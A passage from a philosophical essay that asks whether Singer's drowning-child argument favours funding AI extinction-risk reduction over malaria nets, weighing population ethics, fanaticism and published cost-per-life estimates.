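The prior existence view has a worse problem than the case of the two women. A miserable child does not exist before her parents decide to conceive her, and never will if they decide against it, so on this view her suffering gives them no reason to refrain. McMahan agrees with Singer that this makes the view unacceptable. Defenders of the asymmetry avoid the problem, but they have to say that if Toba had killed our ancestors, the absence of later happy lives would not have made the outcome any worse. They can still deplore the deaths, and may have other reasons to regret the loss of those lives.

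Several philosophers take a position in between. McMahan believes that we have a reason to create people who will have good lives, but that it is weaker than the reason to give the same benefits to someone who exists. In *The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) argue that even if we find the prior existence view more plausible, we could be wrong, so we should give a possible life some weight, such as 10 per cent of the weight of a similar life now. If our survival would allow another 100 billion people to live, they would then count as much as 10 billion people living now, still more than everyone alive when the book appeared.

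This argument should worry anyone who finds the choice between the prior existence view and the total view fairly close. It has less force for someone who thinks possible people have no claims on us, and so sees no reason to choose 10 per cent rather than a millionth. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also present reducing the risk as a cost-effective way to maximise utility. They are addressing people who already think we should do as much good as we can.

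The rescue principle applies only when we can prevent something bad. On the total view, a world with fewer happy people is worse than one with more, other things being equal, but a world can be worse than another without being bad. A concert may be worse without an encore, for example, but the missing encore is not an evil. If every shortfall from the best possible outcome counted as "something bad", Singer's distinction between preventing evils and promoting goods would disappear. Neither the 2013 essay nor *Practical Ethics* shows that the absence of happy people is an evil in itself.

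### Reasons that do not depend on the unborn

People who reject a duty to create happy lives can still regret extinction for other reasons. One is the loss of future achievements, which Beckstead, Singer and Wage cite at the end of their essay. Philosophers use the name perfectionism for the general view that excellence in the arts, sciences and other pursuits has value whether or not it makes anyone happier.

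Perfectionism gives uncertain support to human survival. Thomas Hurka, a leading perfectionist, thinks that adding a lesser achievement to a greater one does not always improve the whole. Mogensen illustrates this with Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been more impressive if he had retired in 1980, after the first two *Godfather* films, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now*. If humanity's best work is behind it, a perfectionist might prefer humanity to end. Even if its best work is still to come, an unwritten symphony is a good we fail to promote. We can regret the loss, but it would be odd to call composing the symphony a rescue.

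Frick's second contribution comes closer to rescue, because it concerns conserving something that already exists. In 2017 he argued that humanity is valuable in itself, because of its unique capacities for thought, feeling and morality, and that the right response to something valuable is to care that it continues to exist. We want the great whales to survive without wanting as many whales as the sea can hold, and on Frick's view we can care about humanity in the same way. People would still have to have children, but as a duty to humanity rather than to the children themselves.

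One of Mogensen's two doubts concerns Frick's attempt to combine this view with the procreation asymmetry. Greedy neutrality can cancel good things as well as bad ones. Suppose that Afryea's well-being rises from 5 to 6 and we add Beom-seok at 1. An outcome in which both had 5 would be better, since it would be equal and contain more well-being. But on the asymmetry, that equal outcome is no better than Afryea living alone at 5, so the first outcome cannot be better than that either, despite her gain. Adding the new lives needed to keep humanity going might cancel the value of its survival in the same way.

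The other doubt is whether humanity deserves to be preserved. The American philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Someone who wants to preserve valuable things might also object to preserving a species that is wiping out so many others. Frick's view could therefore support a duty of rescue, but only for someone who thinks humanity is valuable on the whole. It also doesn't settle how many children's lives we should give up to protect humanity.

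Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, starts instead from what extinction would mean for people alive now. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he asks us to imagine that we will live out our natural lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. In another version, everyone becomes infertile and nobody dies early. Scheffler expects that many of us would lose heart in what we were doing. A cancer researcher or a historian contributes to work that others will continue, and much of its point depends on those successors. If so, the prospect of extinction would damage the lives of people who already exist. That could support a duty to prevent it, though the harm is perhaps less serious than drowning, and an unforeseen extinction would cause no such despair.

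Finneron-Burns, whose contractualist paper cites the 2013 essay, can also count such harms, but only when they fall on existing people. On her account, if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered from the decision, humanity would die out without anyone having been wronged. Many people would still feel that something had gone terribly wrong, but her view would allow them only to regret the extinction, not to accuse anyone of causing it wrongly.

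Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, think contractualists need not be so restrictive. They argue that Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume, without support from their own moral theories, that merely possible people cannot have a claim to exist. If such claims are possible, extinction could wrong the unborn. But it is still hard to see who would hold the claim if extinction happened, because the unborn, unlike the billions of people a catastrophe would kill, would never exist.

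## Does a tiny chance of saving everyone compare with saving one child?

The passer-by at Singer's pond is almost certain to save the child, whereas a $5,500 gift to AI safety will almost certainly not affect whether humanity survives. AI may never threaten our survival, or it may destroy us despite the gift. But if the gift prevents extinction, it saves everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people. If it has one chance in 8.2 billion of doing so, it saves one life in expectation, which is what GiveWell expects the same sum to achieve when spent on mosquito nets.

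### When is a rescue in our power?

Singer's condition that a rescue be "in our power" must allow for rescues that might fail. Suppose the child is too far out to reach, and the passer-by has a rope that gives him a one-in-ten chance of pulling her in. He ought to throw it. If the chance were one in a million and throwing the rope would ruin an expensive coat, hardly anyone would blame him for walking on. Somewhere between these cases, the duty ends or can require only a very small sacrifice.

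On a strict reading of "prevent", we prevent a death only if it would probably have happened without us and probably won't now, so an AI safety donor prevents nothing. On a looser reading, making a death less likely counts as preventing something bad. Donors to malaria charities rely on the looser reading too. In GiveWell's *Why is it so expensive to save lives?* (2021), a gift of $4,500 buys 1,001 nets, of which people use 795, and these protect 1,431 people. About 12 of them would otherwise die in a year, from any cause, and the nets reduce this to 11.4. Over the nets' lifetime, that makes about 1.3 deaths averted, or one after an allowance for what other funders would have paid. Nobody can identify the child whom the donor saved, since the nets lowered each protected person's chance of dying by about 1 in 1,100.

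Small chances of saving different people add up, however. If the deaths are roughly independent, a gift that saves one life on average will save nobody about 37 per cent of the time, but ten such gifts will all fail only about once in 20,000 times. Pooling donations gives no such assurance against extinction. If a thousand donors together lower the risk by one in a million, the chance that they have changed nothing is still 999,999 in a million.

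Most donors to AI safety have only a tiny chance of preventing extinction, even if "our" power means humanity's power. Governments and donors acting together could perhaps remove a large part of the risk. But Singer's reply to the £5 argument is that donors must consider what other people will actually give, and this counts against judging a donation by what everyone could achieve together.

### Expected lives and fanaticism

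One reason to count expected lives is that everyone gains something from a lower risk. If the risk of extinction falls by one in a million, each living person's chance of dying that way falls by the same amount. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, put road deaths in the United States at about 41,000 a year in a population of 330 million, so an American runs roughly a one-in-a-million risk of dying on the roads every three days. Governments pay to remove risks of this size. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $11.8 million, so it will spend about $12 to spare one person a one-in-a-million chance of death.

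Refusing to count small chances also leads to odd results. Suppose a foundation can lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 45,000 for $1 billion. That seems worth considering. But if 200,000 people gave $5,000 each to the same project, each gift would lower the risk by only 1 in 9 billion. If we ignore chances that small, we have to treat every gift as worthless, even though together the gifts lower the risk as much as the foundation's $1 billion would.

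The main objection is that maximizing expected lives saved can justify almost anything. Suppose that on your way to the pond a stranger offers to save a trillion trillion people by magic if you give him your wallet and don't stop for the child. You are nearly sure he is lying. But if you give his story even one chance in a trillion, accepting the offer saves a trillion lives in expectation. If you trust him less than that, he can promise to save more people. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. They call a theory fanatical if it implies that any certain good is worse than any chance above zero, however small, of a large enough prize.

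Someone who wants to avoid fanaticism could ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but would then have to explain why the foundation's project loses its value when many people pay for it. Beckstead proposes an upper limit on the value of any outcome, which avoids this problem. But near the limit, saving another billion people would count for almost nothing. Both solutions are uncomfortable, but so is accepting fanaticism and handing over the wallet.

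The objection is much weaker against the present-people case, the argument for reducing extinction risk that counts only the deaths of people alive now. No mugger can promise to save more than 8.2 billion of them, so the offer soon becomes worthless as its probability falls. Shulman and Thornley prefer arguments about the present generation partly for this reason. They think the argument from future generations "overshoots", because it would require governments to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would never accept that.

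Risk aversion, which people also appeal to, doesn't clearly favour mosquito nets. Donors who hate the idea of achieving nothing will choose nets, but those who care more about how badly things could go for the world might prefer to reduce the risk of extinction, the worst outcome for people now living.

### What one chance in a million is worth

Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,200 of the 8.2 billion people alive, in expectation. Using GiveWell's figure of $5,500 a life for nets, the same number of lives would cost:

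8.2 billion × 1/1,000,000 × $5,500 ≈ $45 million

If only people alive today count, AI safety work is more cost-effective than bed nets when it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million for less than $45 million. This means that $1 billion has to lower the risk by at least 0.0022 percentage points. Vitamin A supplements save a life for $3,500, so to beat them, AI safety work would have to achieve the same one-in-a-million reduction for less than $29 million, or about 0.0035 percentage points per $1 billion.

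These figures count all deaths equally. A small child who dies of malaria might lose 60 years of life, while the average person alive today might have 40 left. If we count years instead of lives, the $45 million falls to $30 million. If the catastrophe is ten years away, it falls further, to about $22 million, because everyone will have lived ten of those years by then.

Even a small reduction in the probability of extinction would save many lives in expectation. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes the view of Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who has left mathematical research for AI safety and set up an institute where mathematicians can work on it. Gowers writes that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they will save over eight million lives in expectation. That is right if he means 0.1 percentage points. If he means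 a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 10 per cent, the figure is 820,000. Saving 8.2 million people with bed nets would cost about $45 billion even if the price stayed the same, so a reduction of 0.1 points would be an extraordinary achievement for one institute. Gowers, who sits on its advisory panel, says only that it would be worth doing if they could manage it.

Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use. They consider a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below nine billion, the programme would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation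 uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years. About 80 per cent of this, $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the programme's cost.

A policy can pass this test and still save far fewer lives per dollar than nets, because a government will spend over a thousand times as much to save an American as GiveWell needs to save a child in Nigeria. If we count people in every country, Shulman and Thornley's minimum figures imply a cost of $80,000 per expected life saved. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the effect, which would lower the cost to $16,000. Only about $10 billion of the programme is for AI safety and governance, so we can learn little from these averages about what AI safety achieves on its own.

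Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, considers only AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He gives no weight to future generations and adjusts for the years people have left. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk and how well spending reduces it. In 65 per cent of them, the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of its GDP every year, which is more than $310 billion according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. In 33 per cent, it should spend nothing, because the risk is too small or the spending too ineffective.

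Jones's large figures are hard to reconcile with his own value for a life. In his central case, the country spends 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 per person, and the risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. His equations appear to count the effect of ten years' spending but only one year's cost. His assumptions about effectiveness would also make AI safety a poor choice for donors, since spending a year of American GDP would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

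Supporters of the present-people case start from very different assumptions. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* suggests, with figures from about 2017, that $100 billion could lower existential risk by a percentage point over a century, which is $1,000 a life for a population of 10 billion. The same article cites a more cautious estimate by Greg Lewis of about $300,000 a life. The estimates compare as follows:

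| Estimate | Assumed effect of the money | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | $100 billion removes 1 point of risk | $1,000 |
| GiveWell, for nets | Measured in trials, then modelled | $5,500 |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | $400 billion removes 0.5 points | $16,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, minimum | $400 billion removes 0.1 points | $80,000 |
| Lewis | Assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century | $300,000 |
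| Jones, central case | About $31 trillion removes 0.25 points | $1.5 million |

The cost figures from Jones and from Shulman and Thornley follow from their assumptions and count lives worldwide. The figure for nets is the only measured effect in the table.

### Does spending lower the risk at all?

Researchers can test bed nets by giving them to some villages and not others and counting the deaths, but they can't run a trial like this on extinction. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to estimate what such work achieves, rates randomised trials as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely. It recommends measuring intermediate results instead. A funder could check, for example, whether AI companies adopt a safety test, or whether a training programme produces researchers who stay in the field. A positive result would be evidence that the money accomplished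 something, but someone would still have to guess how much the test or the researchers reduce the risk.

In September 2025 Michael Dickens, replying to a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, said that the simple answer was no. Estimating the risk reduction per dollar, he wrote, would mean making up some numbers that readers would disagree about, and changing them would radically change the result. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* values one more early-career researcher as highly as a few million dollars a year in gifts to GiveWell's charities, on assumptions it calls very conservative, but warns that the answer is very sensitive to unknown quantities. If only living people count, a value of $3 million a year implies that each new researcher lowers the risk by about one in 15 million every year, a figure nobody could check.

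Shulman and Thornley openly rely on judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of possible worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that their programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They have firmer evidence for pandemics, because outbreaks as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century, while there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so it would be worth spending up to $32 billion a year to cut the annual chance of another such outbreak by 0.2 percentage points.

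Some spending might raise the risk. Research that makes AI systems more reliable also makes them easier to sell, and could bring more dangerous ones sooner. A safety test that misses the real problem could give a company false confidence. Anyone estimating the benefit of this spending has to subtract these effects.

The present-people case doesn't need spending to be very effective, though. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If the risk is 5 per cent, $1 billion has to remove only about one part in 2,300 of it to match nets. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, it has to remove one part in 45. People who take the researchers' estimates seriously can reasonably believe that well-chosen work meets this standard, but they can't demonstrate it as GiveWell can for nets.

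### Thorstad's three mistakes

Many advocates would answer that these comparisons leave out nearly everyone who matters, since future people could vastly outnumber us. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) assumes the total view for the sake of argument and tries to show that the usual estimates of the benefit of reducing existential risk are far too high. He lists risk aversion and the rejection of fanaticism among other grounds for resisting the argument, but thinks many such objections would be more persuasive if the estimates were lower.

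One mistake is to confuse the risk over all of history with the risk in our own time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the Earth could support 10^16 future lives over the next billion years. On that estimate, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. That reduction is harder to achieve than it sounds, because humanity faces a new risk of extinction every century. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving ten million centuries, it must get the risk per century below about two in a million. Many longtermists put the present risk at 15 to 20 per cent per century. Bostrom's reduction would therefore require every future generation to be about 100,000 times safer than ours, and we have little control over that.

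Another mistake is to ignore the other things that could kill us later. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1 per cent of its current level, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live for another million years. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, it can expect to survive only about four more centuries, so there is much less future to protect. Thorstad recalculated the cost per year of life, first with this background risk and then on the further assumption that the spending reduces biological risk only in the present century:

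| Biological catastrophes expected per century | Original cost per life-year | With 20% background risk | And only this century's risk reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |

His benchmark for global health is about $100 per life-year. All the original estimates in the first two rows are below that, but after both corrections none in the table is. A background risk of 1 per cent worsens the estimates far less, and the most favourable model then still gives $13 to $50 per life-year. So people who argue that humanity is in great danger may be weakening the case for protecting it. They can avoid this if they think the danger is temporary and risk will fall to a very low level afterwards. Thorstad calls this view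 the Time of Perils Hypothesis and doubts it.

The remaining mistake is to assume that the future will be as populous as it could be. MacAskill has imagined 50 million billion future people, with ten billion living on Earth at any time for 500 million years. But fertility is falling almost everywhere. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if it settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. A one-in-a-million reduction in risk would then save 20,000 to 30,000 future lives in expectation. Adding these to the 8,200 present lives makes the case about four times stronger, whereas MacAskill's figure would make it millions of times stronger.

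Projections of fertility over many centuries are hardly more certain than MacAskill's picture. Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a future with 100 trillion people should still expect a million future lives from the same reduction. The same reasoning applies to someone who gives the Time of Perils Hypothesis a small chance. So anyone who averages over all the possibilities can still reach very large estimates despite Thorstad's corrections. But those estimates then depend on both an unlikely future and an unlikely success, which makes them more vulnerable to the charge of fanaticism.

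Thorstad's objections barely affect the case based on people alive today. That case includes no future lives for him to remove, and background risk matters only to the extent that something else might kill the same people first.

### Saving lives now on the total view

Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept the total view and even the assumption of a future with an astronomical number of people, but they doubt that preventing extinction is the best way to increase that number. Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars assumes that the survivors of the less deadly war would eventually repopulate the Earth, but in many economic models they would not.

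In these models, how many children people have depends on their wages and wealth, which depend on the amount of capital per worker. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the world's people and destroys half its factories and farms. The survivors have as much capital each as before, so they earn the same and have the same number of children. Every later generation is half as large as it would have been, so half of all future lives are lost. Preventing such a war would therefore be worth half as much as preventing extinction.

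Saving individual lives can have a lasting effect for the same reason. Alexandrie and Eden imagine a donor who pays $5,000 to save a life with nets and also gives the region $40,000 in new capital, so that capital per person stays the same. If the donor does this 8,200 times, the population is permanently larger by one part in a million. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million increases the expected number of future people by the same proportion. Both benefits grow equally with the number of people the future could hold, so the donor only has to compare the costs. Saving the lives and providing the capital costs about $370 million. If family size depends on social customs and not on income, the donor can leave out the capital, and the cost falls to roughly $45 million, as in the present-people case.

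Alexandrie and Eden calculate that their package creates about 1,000 times as many future lives per dollar as biosecurity, if biosecurity is as effective as MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves estimate. That estimate implies that cutting extinction risk by one in a million costs about $500 billion. 80,000 Hours assumed $10 million, and at that price preventing extinction would create far more future lives per dollar than the package. So even someone who accepts the total view needs an estimate of what the spending achieves to choose between them.

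Alexandrie and Eden don't recommend the package, and they warn against taking their figure literally, because it depends on an economic model of family size holding indefinitely. Population might instead grow until natural resources limit it, as Thomas Malthus believed. It would then recover from lives lost today, so saving a life would not permanently enlarge it. Preventing extinction would still protect every later generation, but a donor could also make those generations larger by permanently adding to the resources that support them, for example by saving farmland from destruction.

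## Does Singer's principle tell donors to prefer AI safety to aid?

Suppose that preventing extinction counts as a rescue, and that a very small chance of success is enough. Someone with $5,000 to donate could then carry out a rescue by paying for mosquito nets or by funding AI safety. Singer's rescue principle alone does not settle which she should choose.

Singer's principle is hard to apply here because it's unclear what counts as a "sacrifice". The principle doesn't require a rescue if we would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. A donor who funds AI safety gives up the chance to save a child from malaria, and one who pays for bed nets gives up a tiny chance of saving everyone. Suppose the two are of comparable importance. If giving up a rescue counts as a sacrifice, the donor has no duty to make either gift, and apparently may spend the money on a holiday. If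 it doesn't, she has a duty to make both, which she can't afford.

In *Effective Altruism and Extreme Poverty*, Akova (2020) finds the same problem in Singer's moderate version, under which we need not sacrifice anything morally significant. Every serious rescue is morally significant, so if forgoing one counts as a sacrifice, the moderate version never requires anything. If it doesn't count, the principle requires us to prevent every great evil we can, but gives no order of priority, even when one evil is far worse than another. It doesn't even favour the cheaper way of preventing a single evil. Someone prepared to give up either £5 or their home to prevent it would have no reason, on this principle alone, to choose the £5. Akova concludes that Singer's principle leads to altruism but not to effective altruism, which needs a further premise about choosing the effective option.

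The strong version is more helpful when the options are very unequal. If a passer-by can save either one drowning child or a hundred, one death is arguably not comparable to a hundred, so he ought to save the hundred. But our donor is choosing between probably saving a child and very slightly lowering the probability of extinction. She can't tell whether these are comparable until she decides how to weigh small chances and whether to count future people. Even then, to rank options that are fairly close, she needs the premise that one should do the most good with what one gives.

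### What the extra premise implies for $5,000

Suppose the donor accepts this premise and measures good by the expected number of lives saved. At GiveWell's price of $5,500 a life, $5,000 spent on nets saves about 0.9 lives. For AI safety, she could use a figure from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*. They think it reasonable to give at least a 1-in-100,000 chance that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe is extinction and her gift has a proportional effect, it lowers the risk by:

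$5,000 / $1 billion × 1/100,000 = 1 in 20 billion

The number of lives this saves depends on whom she counts:

| People who count | Lives saved by nets | Lives saved by AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion people alive today | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus 20 billion future people | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| The same, plus 100 trillion future people | 0.9 | 5,000 |

The second row uses the low end of Geruso and Spears's projection, and the third uses the smallest of six scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill consider. AI safety overtakes nets once the donor counts about 10 billion future people. The nets column leaves out any lasting effect that saving a life has on the size of later generations.

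The figure of 1 in 100,000 is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the true effect were ten thousand times smaller, nets would save more lives in every row. *Against longtermism*, an online critique of Greaves and MacAskill, complains that one could take money away from any charitable cause by fiddling with numbers like these. Someone might worry about this because almost all of the 5,000 lives in the third row come from an assumption about how many people will exist.

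Akova applies the extra premise only to poverty, and thinks it can conflict with fairness even there. Always doing the most good could mean giving small benefits to many people who are fairly well off instead of large benefits to a few who are very badly off. He favours a method that neither always helps the greater number nor always gives everyone an equal chance. A donor who shares his concern might give extra weight to nets, because they protect some of the world's poorest children, while a lower risk of extinction benefits rich and poor alike.

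### Do duties to the future trump duties to the poor?

Utilitarians accept that we should do as much good as we can. Critics have long complained that this would require rich people to give away almost everything to the poor. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen argues that these critics misunderstand what utilitarianism requires in practice. Because the future could contain so many people, a utilitarian's duties to improve it outweigh any duty to help people who are badly off today.

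Mogensen thinks this holds on several views about future people, but which projects donors should fund depends on the view. On the total view, preventing extinction is a high priority. If average well-being is what matters, preventing extinction may be worth nothing, and a utilitarian should try to make future lives better instead. On the procreation asymmetry, the priority is to prevent miserable lives. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills children after great suffering, affects about one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. At that rate, a future population of 10^16 would include more than 30 billion such children. Preventing extinction would allow these children to be born, so a donor could agree that the future outweighs today's poor and still refuse to fund work to prevent extinction.

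Mogensen argues that several proposals for making utilitarianism less demanding fail when the future is at stake. One proposal lets people count their own welfare more heavily than a stranger's. But Bostrom estimated that 10^16 people could still live. If so, a person would have to value their own life at more than 100 million times a stranger's to avoid a duty to die to reduce existential risk by slightly more than a millionth of a percentage point.

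Another way to limit how much people must give is to require from each person only a fair share of what everyone ought to do together, much like the £5 argument that Singer rejected. Each person would then owe the poor only a little money, but this doesn't reduce duties to the future. If later generations do their share too, humanity is more likely to have a long future, which gives us more reason to protect it now.

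Utilitarians also used to reply that other theories are even more demanding on the poor, because they let rich people keep their money while children die of malaria. Mogensen points out that this reply fails if utilitarians spend the money on protecting the future, because the poor still go without help. He thinks this makes utilitarianism less plausible, so his argument is as much a reason to doubt utilitarianism as to stop buying bed nets. He also assumes that helping the poor isn't the best way to improve the long-term future, since he thinks it would be a striking coincidence if it were. He leaves open how confident we can be of influencing that future at all.

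A defender of aid might reply that we have stronger duties to people who are closer to us in time. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that this is always true of some duties, including the duty to save. But it is hard to decide how much stronger these duties are. Mogensen calculates that if the importance of future people fell by 1 per cent a year, lowering one living person's risk of death by one in a million would matter about as much as saving 4 million billion people in 5,000 years. AI might also kill people who are alive now, so nearness in time doesn't favour aid over AI safety work meant to protect them.

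### Can high stakes create a duty?

Greaves and MacAskill want to persuade people who aren't utilitarians. Their stakes-sensitivity argument runs roughly like this:

1. If a choice could do an enormous amount of good, breaks no serious moral prohibition and involves comparatively minor personal sacrifices, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important choices people face today, including where to give money, are like this.
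3. Therefore, in these choices, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

They believe we ought to choose options that are close to the best for the far future, because those are the options close to the best overall. They compare step 1 to Singer's moderate principle, but his principle is about preventing something bad, while theirs is about choosing nearly the best of all the available options. Step 1 therefore includes a ranking of options, which the rescue principle lacks.

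The argument works best for a donor who has already set aside $5,000 for charity, because she sacrifices very little by switching from nets to AI safety. Its implications for how much she should give in total are less clear. Greaves and MacAskill think there may be a limit to what morality can demand, but that hardly anyone in a rich country is near it. They also deny that high stakes would justify atrocities, partly because the prohibition on atrocities may be close to absolute.

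Some philosophers reject step 1 because they don't think tiny benefits to many people can outweigh a large benefit to one. A net lowers each protected person's chance of dying by about 1 in 1,100, whereas the AI safety gift lowers each living person's by 1 in 20 billion. On this view, the people under the nets have a much stronger claim, no matter how many others the AI safety gift would benefit. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. He would make only a tiny difference to anyone else's safety, but he may still have a duty to fight because so much is at stake. They admit that he isn't giving up a chance to save many identified people. Karri Heikkinen, in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, thinks strong longtermists should argue against such views directly rather than try to accommodate them.

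Another problem is that our choices affect who will exist. Mogensen (2019), in *Staking our future*, argues that a woman might have no duty to delay conceiving even if waiting would be better. If so, an option can be better for the future without being obligatory. Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments clearly ought to fight climate change, an example Singer also used, even though their policies will change who exists. The example gives less support to a duty to prevent extinction, because extinction would leave no future people to suffer from our choice.

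A defender of the argument could also drop the claim that donors have a duty. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that we can have decisive reasons to choose the best option even if we don't call it a duty, since good people want to act well and not just avoid doing wrong. That may persuade the donor, but it gives up the claim that made Singer's essay challenging, that people who don't give are doing wrong.

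Greaves and MacAskill themselves doubt whether the argument applies to an individual donor. They put the chance that a $10,000 gift makes the difference at one in ten billion (this follows from the $1 billion they use elsewhere, not the $10 billion in that example). The closest everyday comparison they find is wearing a seatbelt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion. They are inclined to trust our judgements about what society should do, where the chances are larger, more than our intuitions about such small chances.

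### A duty that applies only to people who give

In *Whether and Where to Give*, Pummer assumes much less than Singer. He grants that people may keep their money when giving would require a large sacrifice, and asks whether they are then free to give it to any charity they like. By his estimate, about half of the 300 or more people he discussed this with found it plausible that they are.

Pummer tests the idea with two runaway trains, one heading for a single person and the other for a hundred. You can stop either train, but only by sacrificing an arm. He thinks you may refuse, but if you are willing to lose the arm, it seems wrong to save the one person instead of the hundred. He infers that, other things being equal, it is wrong to do something much worse than an alternative that requires no greater sacrifice. Our donor may therefore keep her $5,000, but if she gives it away and AI safety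 would do much more good, she shouldn't spend it on nets.

McMahan finds it hard to believe that the only person who does wrong could be the only one who does any good. Pummer answers that someone who saves the one person deliberately refuses to do much better with no extra sacrifice, and that someone who does nothing isn't guilty of this. Another worry is that donors will keep their money to avoid doing wrong. Pummer replies that this would not make his view false, and that he could add that keeping the money for that reason is wrong.

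Pummer's principle is most useful where one charity is clearly much better than another. In his example, $40,000 can train a guide dog for one blind person or pay for surgery that reverses the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, for 2,000 people. We have no such evidence comparing nets with AI safety. Pummer allows that there may be no best charity, only a group of good ones that are hard to compare. A donor attached to one cause also makes a sacrifice in giving to another, although he thinks a slight extra sacrifice is no excuse for choosing the worse charity. He also lets readers restrict the principle to benefits for existing people. In that case, only the first row of the table above matters, and nets do better in that row.

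Pummer says that his argument works just as well for expected good, but the train example is less convincing when the rescue is unlikely to succeed. Suppose that the second train will kill everyone alive, and that your arm has a 1-in-82-million chance of stopping it. That is still a hundred lives in expectation. Yet it is much harder to believe that saving the one person for certain would be wrong. People who already rank options by expected value will accept that it is wrong, but the original example gives others little reason to.

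In *Effective altruism for everyone*, Horton and Pummer (2017) acknowledge that the general principle behind such cases is controversial, and offer a less controversial one about aid. In *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, Sinclair (2018) argues that the duty may apply only when we are satisfying people's claims to our help. People whom AI might kill could have such a claim, but it is much less clear that people who may never exist have one.

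### Splitting the money

A donor who can't compare the two causes could give to both, as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest funder in effective altruism, does. Its policy of worldview diversification is to divide its budget among several moral and empirical outlooks instead of giving all of it to the one judged best. Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation, explained the policy in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He wrote that many comparisons between causes depend on very debatable questions, such as whether a chicken has almost no moral importance or at least 1 to 10 per cent as much as a human.

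Karnofsky's case for dividing money among different outlooks depends on uncertainty about which outlook is right and on diminishing returns, since a large funder soon funds the best projects in any one field. Investors diversify to avoid bankruptcy, but Karnofsky says that philanthropists have no comparable reason to fear failure, and that Open Philanthropy aims to be risk neutral. He also compares the policy to an agreement that supporters of different outlooks might make if they didn't know which outlook would control the money. They could well prefer to share it so that every cause got something.

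Diminishing returns hardly matter for $5,000, so if our donor could measure both gifts on one scale, she would do the most good by giving everything to the better one. She has a reason to split the money only if she doubts that such a scale exists, or wants to be fair to outlooks she partly believes. If she is 60 per cent confident in the outlook that favours aid, for example, she might give $3,000 to nets and $2,000 to AI safety.

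Besides confidence, a split could depend on how much value is at stake on each outlook, or on possible agreements between the outlooks about fairness. Karnofsky considers both in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018). If the split depended only on the value at stake, almost all the money would go to the outlook that counts trillions of future people, which is the result the split was meant to avoid. Preventing this requires some idea of fairness, which no calculation of expected value can supply.

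Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes an attempt to make each extra dollar do equal good "within and sometimes across cause areas". The organisation still faces decisions in which more money for one worldview means less for another. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that he at first doubted that his colleagues' work on AI was as important or tractable as they believed. He now sees continued rapid progress in AI as the default. Evidence about AI can therefore change how much weight someone gives a worldview even if their ethics stay the same.

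### Crary's objection to impartial calculation

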